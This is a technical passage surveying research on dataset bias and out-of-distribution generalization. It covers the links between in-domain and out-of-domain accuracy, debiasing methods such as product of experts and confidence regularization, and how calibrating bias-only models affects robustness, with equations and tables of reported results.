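*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) distinguishes two cases that look the same on a challenge set. In the first, the core cue only partly predicts the label, so even the best possible in-domain classifier uses the bias cue and fails when that cue's link to the label is reversed. In the second, the core cue fully predicts the label, so a classifier could be perfect on both in-domain and challenge data, but trained classifiers still fail in practice. The artificial task of Puli and colleagues is an example of the second case, because its core cue always equals the label. The model relies on the bias there because of how it learns, and removing that reliance need not reduce accuracy.

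Removing a cue can hurt a model with limited data. An article from the Stanford AI Lab explains that removing spurious features can lower accuracy, and can help some groups in the test data while harming others. It discusses linear regression without noise, where a model with more features than training examples can fit the data in many ways. A drop in accuracy after debiasing therefore does not prove that the core cue was too weak.

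### The case for a positive relation

The largest body of evidence suggests that models with higher in-domain accuracy tend to have higher out-of-domain accuracy too. If bias cues often outweighed core cues, these models should often have lower out-of-domain accuracy. The evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each one on in-domain and out-of-domain data. It plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution function to stretch the ends of the range, and fitted a straight line.

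The fit was often nearly perfect. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a newly collected version of that dataset. It was 0.996 for the equivalent test on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. On CIFAR-10, changing model size, the amount of training data or training time moved models along the line but not off it. Out-of-domain accuracy was usually lower than in-domain accuracy, but the two rose together.

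Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, which tests tumor detection in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% out-of-domain. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The relation was also less regular on a different split of a wildlife dataset.

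Their theory makes clear why dataset bias might be another exception. They consider two classes of points scattered around opposite means, μ and −μ, and a linear classifier that separates them. Out-of-domain, the mean is multiplied by a constant α and moved in a random direction, and the spread is multiplied by γ. In high dimensions, the accuracies then satisfy approximately

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy)

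where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% in-domain accuracy scores about 82% out-of-domain, and one with 95% scores about 88%.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. A random direction in a high-dimensional space will rarely coincide with the cue that a classifier relies on. But people who build challenge sets choose the direction deliberately. McCoy and colleagues, for example, wrote HANS to contradict a rule they suspected models of using. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be highly nonlinear when an adversary who knows the models picks the shift. Their experiments are all on images, and most of the shifts do not target a particular cue. The straight lines are therefore strong evidence about ordinary changes in data, but little evidence about performance on HANS or PAWS.

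### The case for an inverse relation

The most direct challenge came from Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, which they extended in 2023 with more datasets. They use a linear model to explain how an inverse relation can arise. In it, the target y depends on invariant features, and spurious features depend on y:

y = γᵀx_inv + noise, x_spu = y + α × noise

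The invariant features relate to y in the same way in every domain, but α, which sets how noisy a spurious feature is, differs between in-domain and out-of-domain data. If α changes enough, giving the model one more spurious feature provably lowers its in-domain loss and raises its out-of-domain loss.

Suppose there is one invariant feature and one spurious feature, γ is 1, and the invariant feature and both noise terms have a variance of 1. A model that uses only the invariant feature has an expected squared error of 1 on all data. If α is 0.5 in training, the best in-domain model is 0.2 x_inv + 0.8 x_spu, with an error of 0.2. Its out-of-domain error is 2.6 if α rises to 2, but 0.68 if α rises only to 1, which is still better than ignoring the spurious feature. A spurious feature can therefore become less reliable and still be worth using, and in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy conflict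 only when the shift is large enough.

Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took 10 copies of an image network that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with 10 random seeds for 1 to 10 passes over the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then trained further last layers in groups of 24, adding a penalty that pushes the members of a group to use different features:

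loss = classification loss + λ Σₓ Σᵢ<ⱼ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the frozen network's output for image x, gᵢ(h) is the highest score that classifier i gives to any label, and λ is 10. The gradient of a linear classifier's score for a label is that label's weight vector, so the penalty keeps the classifiers' weight vectors from pointing in the same direction.

Among the ordinary models built on one frozen network, longer training usually went with slightly higher in-domain and lower out-of-domain accuracy. The differences were mostly within about two points on either scale. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. Out-of-domain accuracy rose with in-domain accuracy up to a peak, then fell as in-domain accuracy kept rising. This pattern was clearer for some of the 10 networks than for others.

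Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary models trained for 10 passes, with all 10 networks together. The downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with similar in-domain accuracy but very different out-of-domain accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line in a large study that reported no trade-off. Choosing models by their in-domain accuracy has a similar effect because it discards those that are more robust but less accurate in-domain.

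The criticism applies less well to *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller and colleagues varied the length of training and listed Camelyon17 as an exception. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* accepts, in a reply to reviewers in its supplement, that they showed a strong correlation on many benchmarks and did not claim it for all of them. It objects that later researchers treated the correlation as a general rule and stopped checking it.

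For the five further datasets, Teney and colleagues dropped the diversity penalty and compared standard training methods after every pass. They report inverse patterns on four of the five, though of very different strength:

| Task | Relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorting research abstracts from different years into 172 subjects | clearly inverse |
| Waterbirds | clearly inverse |
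| CivilComments | inverse when they fine-tuned a small BERT, minimal conflict when they trained only a linear layer |
| Classifying yearbook portraits from different years | mostly positive, slightly inverse among the most accurate models |
| Predicting hospital readmission | mostly positive |

These results show that the conflict occurs in real data, including text, but not that it is unavoidable for the task. An inverse pattern means that the best in-domain model in the sample was not the best out-of-domain model, but a model outside the sample might beat both. Teney and colleagues point out that this has already happened on Camelyon17, where methods that build in knowledge about the task exceed the best scores in their sample on both kinds of data. In the two-cue example, such methods strengthen the core cue. Collecting more data in the same way would not remove the bias, because the other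 cue would be just as strongly linked to the label in the larger dataset.

For natural language inference, the evidence they cite is mixed. They found an inverse pattern on three benchmarks in a table published by Gokhale and colleagues, who had not pointed it out. But they also cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that BERT models trained from different random seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS. If changing the random seed can raise HANS accuracy without lowering MNLI accuracy, at least some of the reliance on word overlap is unnecessary for in-domain accuracy.

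### Later work on the correlation

The positive relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy seems to depend heavily on the choice of test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a spurious feature, and prove that the straight-line relation disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading out-of-domain datasets they examined still showed the line. They conclude that these datasets cannot test robustness to bias, because using the bias cue does not lower accuracy on them. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the same group also found harmful spurious correlations in CivilComments, a text dataset, so the problem is not confined to images.

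An average can also hide the conflict. Suppose one model scores 70% on half of an out-of-domain test set and 60% on the other half, while a second model with higher in-domain accuracy scores 85% and 55%. The second model has the higher average, 70% against 65%, but does worse on half the examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such subsets by selecting the out-of-domain examples for which the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is lowest. They then measured the correlation again on models not used in the selection.

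For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a selected subset containing 77% of the examples. Across 710 language models trained on CivilComments, about half of the examples formed a subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, the largest such subset held only 6% of the images. A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but these persisted in new models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples were not merely difficult. The search cannot identify the cue responsible for the negative correlations.

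In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on only 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar dataset. They then measured accuracy on seven other test sets, including HANS and PAWS. The table gives the averages of three runs for the OPT models trained on MNLI. Guessing scores 50% on each test.

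| OPT model, parameters | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 81.6 | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 84.7 | 55.5 | 47.3 |
| 13 billion | 87.3 | 57.0 | 48.5 |
| 30 billion | 89.0 | 59.3 | 48.6 |

HANS accuracy rose with MNLI accuracy, as expected if larger models detect the core cue better and rely less on the bias cue. But HANS scores varied by 3 to 8 points between runs, and even the largest model was not far above chance.

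Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether models that do well on one challenge set also do well on others. Because a better model tends to score higher everywhere, they first predicted each out-of-domain score from the in-domain score at the same point in training, and correlated only what was left over:

e = out-of-domain score − score predicted from in-domain accuracy, ρ = corr(e₁, e₂)

They found no general trend. Results on the same two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. This makes it doubtful that a model has a single level of "robustness" that trades off against in-domain accuracy. The in-domain accuracy lost by ignoring a cue depends on the cue, and a gain on HANS may bring no gain on PAWS.

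### What this view predicts for confidence regularization

Under confidence regularization, a main model that fits its soft labels perfectly keeps the teacher's predictions on in-domain inputs. If the bias cue outweighs the core cue, the main model therefore also keeps the teacher's reliance on the bias. In the earlier example, the core cue is right 80% of the time and the bias cue is right 90% of the time. On inputs where the cues disagree, a well-trained teacher gives the bias cue's label a probability of 0.69. The bias weight β is 0.9 if that label is correct and 0.1 if it is not, so the scaled probabilities are 0.52 and 0.67, and their average over these inputs is 0.57. The main model is less confident than the teacher but still follows the bias cue, so it has the same accuracy as the teacher, 90% in-domain and 10% out-of-domain.

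Product of experts is at the opposite extreme. With an accurate bias-only model, it removes the bias cue's 9-to-1 odds and leaves a probability of 0.8 for the core cue's label, so the main model scores 80% on both kinds of data. If some loss is unavoidable, the two methods are at different ends of a trade-off, and neither is a better solution to the same problem.

Confidence regularization can improve robustness without in-domain loss only where the two goals do not conflict. Such cases include out-of-domain inputs that combine evidence in ways that are rare or absent in training, because the main model can differ from its teacher on them without losing in-domain accuracy. HANS may be one such case, since its sentences are simple and their structure leaves no doubt about the label. With the overlap features, product of experts only matched confidence regularization on HANS, so its loss of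 accuracy on MNLI was not necessary for that degree of robustness. A higher score on HANS might still require some in-domain loss.

The results with the hypothesis-only model are more consistent with the trade-off. Product of experts gained twice as much as confidence regularization on MNLI-hard, but only product of experts lost accuracy on the MNLI development set. The wording of a hypothesis could well help predict the label of pairs that annotators found ambiguous, and a model that stops using it would then get more of those pairs wrong.

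On QQP, confidence regularization lost in-domain accuracy too. Giving up a useful cue cannot fully explain that loss, because the soft labels never change the teacher's prediction. The main model scored lower than its teacher, so it must have failed to match the teacher's predictions on some examples.

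## The view that the loss comes from badly calibrated estimates of the bias

A bias-only model can overestimate or underestimate how strongly the bias cue predicts the label, and a debiasing method then removes too much or too little of the cue's influence. If it removes too much, the main model treats the cue as evidence against the label it usually accompanies and gets easy in-domain examples wrong. Xiong and colleagues developed this explanation for product of experts and related methods. If they are right, recalibrating an overconfident bias-only model should recover part of the in-domain loss and also raise accuracy on challenge sets.

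### Splitting the evidence in two

Xiong and colleagues start from the same decomposition as Clark and colleagues, which splits the evidence for a label between the core cue, x_core, and the bias cue, x_bias:

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_core) × P(y | x_bias) / P(y)

The decomposition assumes that the two cues are independent given the label. For word overlap, this means that entailed pairs with full overlap are, on average, no clearer in meaning than other entailed pairs. The assumption is doubtful for negation words, which are part of a sentence's meaning as well as a cue to its label. Xiong and colleagues prove that the decomposition also follows from an assumption about data collection. They assume that the bias cue is unrelated to the label in an unbiased population, and that the two become linked because the people who select examples aim for a particular label based on the cue alone.

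When the labels are equally common, dividing P(y | x) by an accurate estimate of P(y | x_bias) leaves P(y | x_core), the prediction from the core cue. Product of experts performs this division implicitly, using the bias-only model's probability b as the estimate, so any error in b passes into the main model.

### How errors in the estimate affect the main model

Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about these errors. Both assume two equally common labels and a main model that fits its training objective perfectly.

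**Robustness.** Take all the inputs to which the bias-only model gives the same probability l for label 0. Its calibration error on this group is

|l − P(y = 0 | group)|

Debiasing succeeds on an input if the main model predicts the label that the core cue alone would favor. Suppose P(y = 0 | x_bias) lies between l₀ − ε and l₀ + ε throughout the group. Then, once the calibration error exceeds a threshold δ, the share of successes declines as the error grows. The threshold depends on l₀, ε and the certainty of the core cue on the least clear input:

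α = min over x_core of max over y of P(y | x_core)

Suppose the bias cue points to entailment with a true probability of 0.8. If the core cue is right 90% of the time, the main model follows it as long as the bias-only model assigns entailment a probability between 0.31 and 0.97. If the core cue is right only 60% of the time, that probability must be between 0.73 and 0.86. When the bias-only model's estimate is below the range, the main model still follows the bias cue if the cues disagree, and when the estimate is above the range, the main model rejects entailment even if both cues point to it. Good calibration therefore matters most in tasks with ambiguous examples, such as natural language inference.

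**In-domain accuracy.** Let ŷ(x) be the most probable label given the whole input, which is the best possible in-domain prediction, and let ỹ(x) be the main model's prediction. Then

ỹ(x) ≠ ŷ(x) exactly when b(ŷ(x)) > P(ŷ(x) | x)

If P is the true probability of the best label and b is the bias-only model's probability for it, the main model predicts that label when P / b > (1 − P) / (1 − b), which simplifies to P > b.

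The theorem compares b with the probability given the whole input, so even a perfectly calibrated bias-only model causes in-domain errors when the bias cue outweighs the core cue.

Lowering the bias-only model's confidence never adds in-domain errors. Together, the theorems predict that recalibrating an overconfident bias-only model can improve both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, while recalibrating an underconfident one improves robustness but lowers in-domain accuracy.

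### An overconfident bias-only model

The two-cue example can show how much damage overconfidence does. This time the core cue is right on 90% of sentence pairs and the bias cue on 80%, so a classifier that ignores the bias cue loses no in-domain accuracy. When both cues point to entailment, the true odds of entailment are 9 × 4, or 36 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.973. A calibrated bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing 36 by 4 leaves odds of 9 to 1, so the main model predicts entailment with a probability of 0.90, which matches the core cue's accuracy.

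If the bias-only model instead gives entailment a probability of 0.98, its odds are 49 to 1. Dividing 36 by 49 gives odds of 0.73 to 1, or a probability of 0.42, so the main model predicts against the label that both cues support. When the cues disagree, the main model still follows the core cue, but with a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90. It now predicts against the bias cue on every pair, so its in-domain accuracy falls from 90% to 20%. Sanh and colleagues observed something similar with a large bias-only model.

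The example exaggerates the usual effect. Its agreeing pairs all carry the same evidence, so they all change label once b passes 0.973. In real data the strength of the evidence varies, and only the pairs whose true probability is below b change label. A real main model also does not fit its objective perfectly.

Temperature scaling can correct the main model's prediction without fully calibrating the bias-only model. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the bias-only model's odds from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a probability of 0.93. This still overstates the bias, but it is below 0.973, so the main model predicts entailment again. Full calibration would take a temperature of about 2.8.

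### Recalibrating the bias-only model

Xiong and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main one. They compared temperature scaling with Dirichlet calibration, which can also move probability from one label to another:

b′ = softmax(W log b + c)

The matrix W and the vector c come from minimizing cross-entropy with a penalty against overfitting. Temperature scaling is the special case in which c is zero and W multiplies every log-probability by the same constant.

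The table shows results for product of experts with four bias-only models. The main model was BERT, and each score is the average of five runs. The "small-sample BERT" is a copy of BERT trained on 2,000 MNLI examples, for use when the bias is unknown. The calibration error, given in percent, is a version of ECE that covers the probabilities of all labels. The MNLI-hard scores are for the mismatched version.

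| Bias-only model | Measure | Ordinary BERT | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | calibration error | – | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| | MNLI | 84.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Small-sample BERT | calibration error | – | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| | MNLI | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
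| Hypothesis-only | calibration error | – | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| | MNLI | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| | MNLI-hard | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Claim-only | calibration error | – | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| | FEVER | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |

The overlap results are the strongest support for the calibration view. The bias-only model was overconfident, and Dirichlet calibration removed almost all of the in-domain accuracy loss while raising accuracy on HANS. The discarded-signal explanation does not easily explain both improvements, because methods that simply returned training signal to biased examples often made the main model more biased again.

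The gain could also come from the main model receiving more accurate predictions, because Dirichlet calibration raised the overlap model's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. It recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost on MNLI, several times the variation between runs, so calibration accounts for most of the in-domain recovery. The benefit on HANS is uncertain, because the gain was only 1.0 point on a test where runs varied by about 3 points.

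Two other ways of combining the models gave similar results for the overlap bias. With Dirichlet calibration, the accuracy of the related method of He and colleagues rose from 81.8% to 83.6% on MNLI and from 66.5% to 69.8% on HANS. Reweighting each example by the inverse of its bias weight gained about a point on both datasets. Learned-mixin, however, dropped from 65.5% to 62.7% on HANS. The theorems do not cover learned-mixin, because its learned factor g(x) can alter the bias-only model's confidence again during training.

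Xiong and colleagues also set the temperature by hand, from 0.7 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. The main model's in-domain accuracy on MNLI rose as the bias-only model became less confident. This agrees with the in-domain theorem, but it also means that higher in-domain accuracy alone is not evidence of better calibration. A high enough temperature would also raise it, by restoring ordinary training, in which the main model learns the bias.

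Utama and colleagues annealed the bias-only model, lowering its confidence by raising its temperature on a fixed schedule. Xiong and colleagues also raised the temperature, but they calibrated the model by fitting the temperature to data. With a BERT trained on a small sample as the bias-only model, both methods gained more than a point on MNLI, but HANS accuracy fell by 1.7 points with annealing and rose by 0.9 with the fitted temperature. The comparison is only slight evidence for calibration, since it spans two studies and Xiong and colleagues had no separate HANS development data for choosing which version of their models to report.

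The hypothesis-only model is the most informative case because it was underconfident. Recalibration made it more confident, and in-domain accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.9% with temperature scaling and 82.7% with Dirichlet calibration. These differences are small, but two of the other combining methods showed the same steady decline. Accuracy on MNLI-hard barely changed. On a second set of hard pairs, selected by give-away patterns in the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.6%, though runs varied by more than 2 points. The calibration view predicted the direction of the in-domain change, but the result also shows that better calibration does not always reduce the in-domain loss. Better estimates of this bias increased it, as one would expect if the wording of a hypothesis carries useful information.

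On FEVER, Dirichlet calibration brought in-domain accuracy back to that of ordinary BERT, whereas temperature scaling lowered it by 2 points. Xiong and colleagues excluded FEVER from their test of the in-domain theorem because the proportions of labels differ between its training and development sets. The challenge-set scores agree with the robustness theorem. Both kinds of calibration raised them, and Dirichlet calibration, which reduced the calibration error more, also raised the scores more.

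Calibration made little consistent difference on images. In a test with nine classes from ImageNet, the bias-only model was a network limited to small image patches, so it relied on texture. In-domain accuracy with product of experts stayed between 94.6% and 94.7%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that mislead standard networks, accuracy went from 31.8% to 31.9% with temperature scaling and to 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another, which would make the core cue clearer and let the main model tolerate larger errors in the bias estimate.

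### What a miscalibrated β does to soft labels

Xiong and colleagues did not test confidence regularization, but its formula indicates how errors in the bias weight would affect it. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.80, β rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and the temperature 1/(1 − β) rises from 5 to 50. In the example with a 90% core cue and an 80% bias cue, a well-trained teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.97 when both cues support it. For a correctly labelled pair of this kind, the soft label for entailment is 0.67 when β is 0.80, but only 0.52 when β is 0.98.

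The main model's best output averages over the pairs where the cues are right and the pairs where they are wrong. The table shows the probability the model should give to the label the core cue supports.

| Cues | Teacher | Confidence regularization, calibrated | Confidence regularization, overconfident | Product of experts, calibrated | Product of experts, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
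| Agree | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Disagree | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Confidence regularization's target for the right label never drops below 0.5 here, because the scaling cannot change the teacher's ranking of the labels. A miscalibrated β is therefore less harmful than in product of experts, at least in theory. But a target of 0.53 only slightly favors the right label, so a small error in fitting it could change the main model's prediction.

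The overconfident estimate also makes the main model less confident when the cues agree than when they disagree, so the bias cue now counts against its usual label. With a calibrated estimate, the cue still slightly favors its usual label. An underconfident estimate would flatten the teacher's predictions on biased examples too little and leave more of the teacher's reliance on the cue.

Underconfidence may partly explain why confidence regularization gained so little on MNLI-hard, since Utama and colleagues used the same type of hypothesis-only model. It cannot explain why product of experts gained more with that model. A high β can also be well calibrated. In QQP, Utama and colleagues found that β exceeded 0.8 on 53% of the training examples, but the overlap model labelled almost 80% of them correctly, so much of this confidence may be justified. If it is, recalibration would not make the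 soft labels much sharper.

### Calibrating finished models

Calibration can also correct a model that has already learned the bias. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, did this for chest X-rays in which a drain accompanied most cases of collapsed lung. An ordinary classifier learns that the disease is common among patients with drains and rare among the others. Kina and Petersen recalibrate its output separately for the two groups, as if the disease were equally common in both. If r is the predicted probability and π the share of diseased patients in the group, the correction for a common share of one half is

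new odds = [r / (1 − r)] / [π / (1 − π)]

This method applies the division from the decomposition above at test time, with the drain as the bias cue. In practice, they fitted a flexible calibration curve for each group on validation data. Using the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

On test images where the drain contradicted the disease label, recalibration raised the AUC of an ordinary network from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had evidently learned the signs of disease as well as the drain. Where the drain agreed with the label, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, which shows that removing a cue's contribution still lowers performance when the network relied heavily on that cue. The test set had only 100 images, but the differences are large.

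Another approach keeps the bias cue's contribution and adds a second model that does not depend on the cue. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a robust one. They set each model's temperature so that its average confidence on in-domain validation data matched its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities. The procedure used no out-of-domain data.

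They tested this on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions, new species within a class of animals, and photographs in place of sketches. The robust models came from several methods, including removing unreliable inputs and retraining only a network's last layer.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated average | 90.3 | 74.5 |

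The average of the two models beat each model in-domain and out-of-domain. The theory behind this result uses the same independence assumption as product of experts. If the outputs of two calibrated models are independent given the label and the labels are equally common, multiplying their probabilities is the most accurate way to combine them in-domain. Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead because this was somewhat more reliable out-of-domain.

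Calibration matters because an overconfident model can dominate the combination. Across these eleven shifts and three others with reversed cues, the calibrated average scored 74.7% out-of-domain, compared with 73.1% without calibration and 72.1% with weights tuned for in-domain accuracy. Most of the improvement over the standard model's 64.3% came from combining the models, and calibration added 1.6 points.

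Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found the same problem when they averaged the parameters of a pre-trained image model and a fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned copy was highly overconfident out of domain. Fine-tuning it with methods that limit confidence, such as label smoothing, raised the combined model's out-of-domain accuracy by about 1.9 points.

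In-domain calibration does not guarantee calibration elsewhere. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, prove an upper bound on out-of-domain error that includes the in-domain calibration error, but the bound is low only if the input features are also sufficiently varied. After Kumar and colleagues calibrated their models, the standard models had an average ECE of 1.6% in-domain and 11.3% out-of-domain, while the robust ones had 2.3% and 6.8%. On satellite images from new regions, the standard model was more confident than the robust one, even though it was less accurate.

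A single weighting may also suit one kind of data better than the other. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, varied the share of a fine-tuned model in such a combination. In-domain accuracy on ImageNet peaked at a share of 0.5 and out-of-domain accuracy at 0.3. Choosing the best share for out-of-domain data lowered in-domain accuracy by 3.6 points. They reduced this conflict by setting the share separately for each image, giving the fine-tuned model more weight on images similar to the training images that only it had classified correctly. Compared with a fixed share, this raised out-of-domain accuracy from 60.2% to 61.8%, while in-domain accuracy barely changed, from 82.2% to 82.3%.

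The calibrated average is more seriously limited when a bias cue reverses. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is at least as accurate as either the standard or the robust model if the standard model's cues are absent or uniformly weaker out-of-domain. If those cues instead point to the wrong label, the combination's accuracy lies between those of the two models. They confirmed this on Waterbirds, CivilComments and a version of MNLI in which negation words were no longer associated with contradiction. On the groups where each model did worst, the standard models averaged 61%, the robust models 83% and the combination about 75%, based on the reported averages.

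Challenge sets for dataset bias are closer to the case where the cue is reversed. The proof for that case also holds when the cue is merely uninformative, as word overlap is on HANS, so adding the standard model back cannot improve on the robust model there. Utama and colleagues also saw no improvement when they restored the bias-only model at test time.

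## Whether a less confident model relies less on the bias

Confidence regularization assumes that a model which is less confident on biased examples also relies less on the bias cue. But lower confidence does not always mean less reliance. On Colored MNIST, the network with a penalty on its outputs was less confident in the color but still followed it when an image showed nothing else. Researchers have examined the assumption only indirectly, by comparing models' confidence with their accuracy and by testing how easily a simple classifier can read the bias from a model's internal representation.

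### The calibration results of 2020

Utama and colleagues expected their training objective to discourage overconfident predictions, including wrong ones, so they measured ECE on the two MNLI development sets. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Method | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

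Confidence regularization gave the best calibration on both sets, but the methods rank differently on calibration than on the challenge sets. Learned-mixin was worse calibrated than ordinary BERT but scored higher on HANS and MNLI-hard. Product of experts had a higher ECE than confidence regularization but did equally well on HANS and better on MNLI-hard. A model can evidently become more robust without becoming better calibrated in-domain.

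Flattened soft labels would also lower the ECE by themselves. If ordinary BERT was overconfident, any training that lowers its confidence will reduce the ECE until the model becomes underconfident, and the training could make it very underconfident. With a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a bias cue that is right 80% of the time, a main model that fitted its soft labels perfectly would have a confidence of 0.68 when the cues agree and 0.62 when they conflict. Its accuracy would still be 90%, so its ECE would be about 24%, all of it from underconfidence. BERT did not become that underconfident, but an ECE of 5.4% could come from slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence. The comparison also leaves out self-distillation without scaling, so it cannot separate the effect of the bias weights from the effect of having a teacher.

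In the confidence histograms for the matched MNLI set, the model trained with the hypothesis-only bias weights spread its confidence more smoothly over the range. For HANS, Utama and colleagues plotted the pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. The confidence-regularized model was less confident on these pairs, and more likely to be right when it was confident.

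The soft labels train the model to be less confident on overlapping pairs, so lower confidence on them shows only that the training carried over to new sentences. Confident predictions that are correct are better evidence that the model relies less on overlap, because every pair in this group has complete overlap and the correct answer is always "not entailed". To predict this confidently, the model must have given more weight to something other than overlap, presumably sentence structure.

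### Why in-domain calibration does not penalize the bias

The example with the two cues also shows why a low in-domain ECE says little about bias. Compare a model that uses both cues with one that uses only the core cue:

| Cues | Share of pairs | Core cue right | Confidence, both cues | Confidence, core cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 74% | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.90 |
| Conflict | 26% | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.90 |

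Both models predict the label that the core cue supports, so both are 90% accurate. Both also have an ECE of zero, but the core-only model does so because its calibration errors cancel. It is underconfident by 0.07 when the cues agree and overconfident by 0.21 when they conflict. All its predictions have the same confidence, so they fall into one bin, where average confidence equals average accuracy.

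Measuring calibration separately for the two rows would make the model that uses the bias look better. That model also has the lower cross-entropy, 0.25 against 0.33. In-domain calibration therefore either fails to distinguish the models or favors the biased one.

Suppose the bias cue is right only half the time on out-of-domain data. The core cue is then right on 90% of pairs whether or not the two cues agree, so the core-only model remains perfectly calibrated. For the model that uses both cues, its confidence is still 0.973 when they agree and 0.692 when they disagree, so its ECE rises to 14%.

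Current models show a similar gap between ordinary tests and challenge sets. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested seven small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The table compares four of them on 300 pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and 300 pairs from HANS. All figures are percentages.

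| Model, parameters | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI ECE | HANS accuracy | HANS ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, 0.4 billion | 96.0 | 5.2 | 73.7 | 17.8 |
| Tev1, 0.8 billion | 86.7 | 3.7 | 67.7 | 18.9 |
| d1, 3 billion | 91.7 | 7.1 | 94.3 | 6.4 |
| Tev1, 4 billion | 93.3 | 2.9 | 93.3 | 3.0 |

On e-SNLI, the smaller Tev1 model has a lower ECE than d1, though the difference is within the uncertainty of such a small sample. On HANS, its ECE is three times as high. Both models with fewer than a billion parameters got only 16% to 21% right on the non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, a weakness that their calibration on e-SNLI did not reveal.

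A low ECE on a challenge set does not prove that a model has stopped using the bias. Delaunay fitted a temperature to part of the HANS pairs and applied it to the rest, which cut the smaller Tev1 model's ECE from 18.9% to 3.7%. This lowered the model's confidence, but temperature scaling with two labels leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model still got about a third of the pairs wrong and relied on overlap as much as before.

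**Shortcuts in well-calibrated models.** Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), looked for a relation between ECE and superficial cues in five fine-tuned language models, among them BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. For each prediction, they used gradients to find the three words or word pieces that contributed most. They also scored how strongly each word w goes with each label y in the data:

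LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

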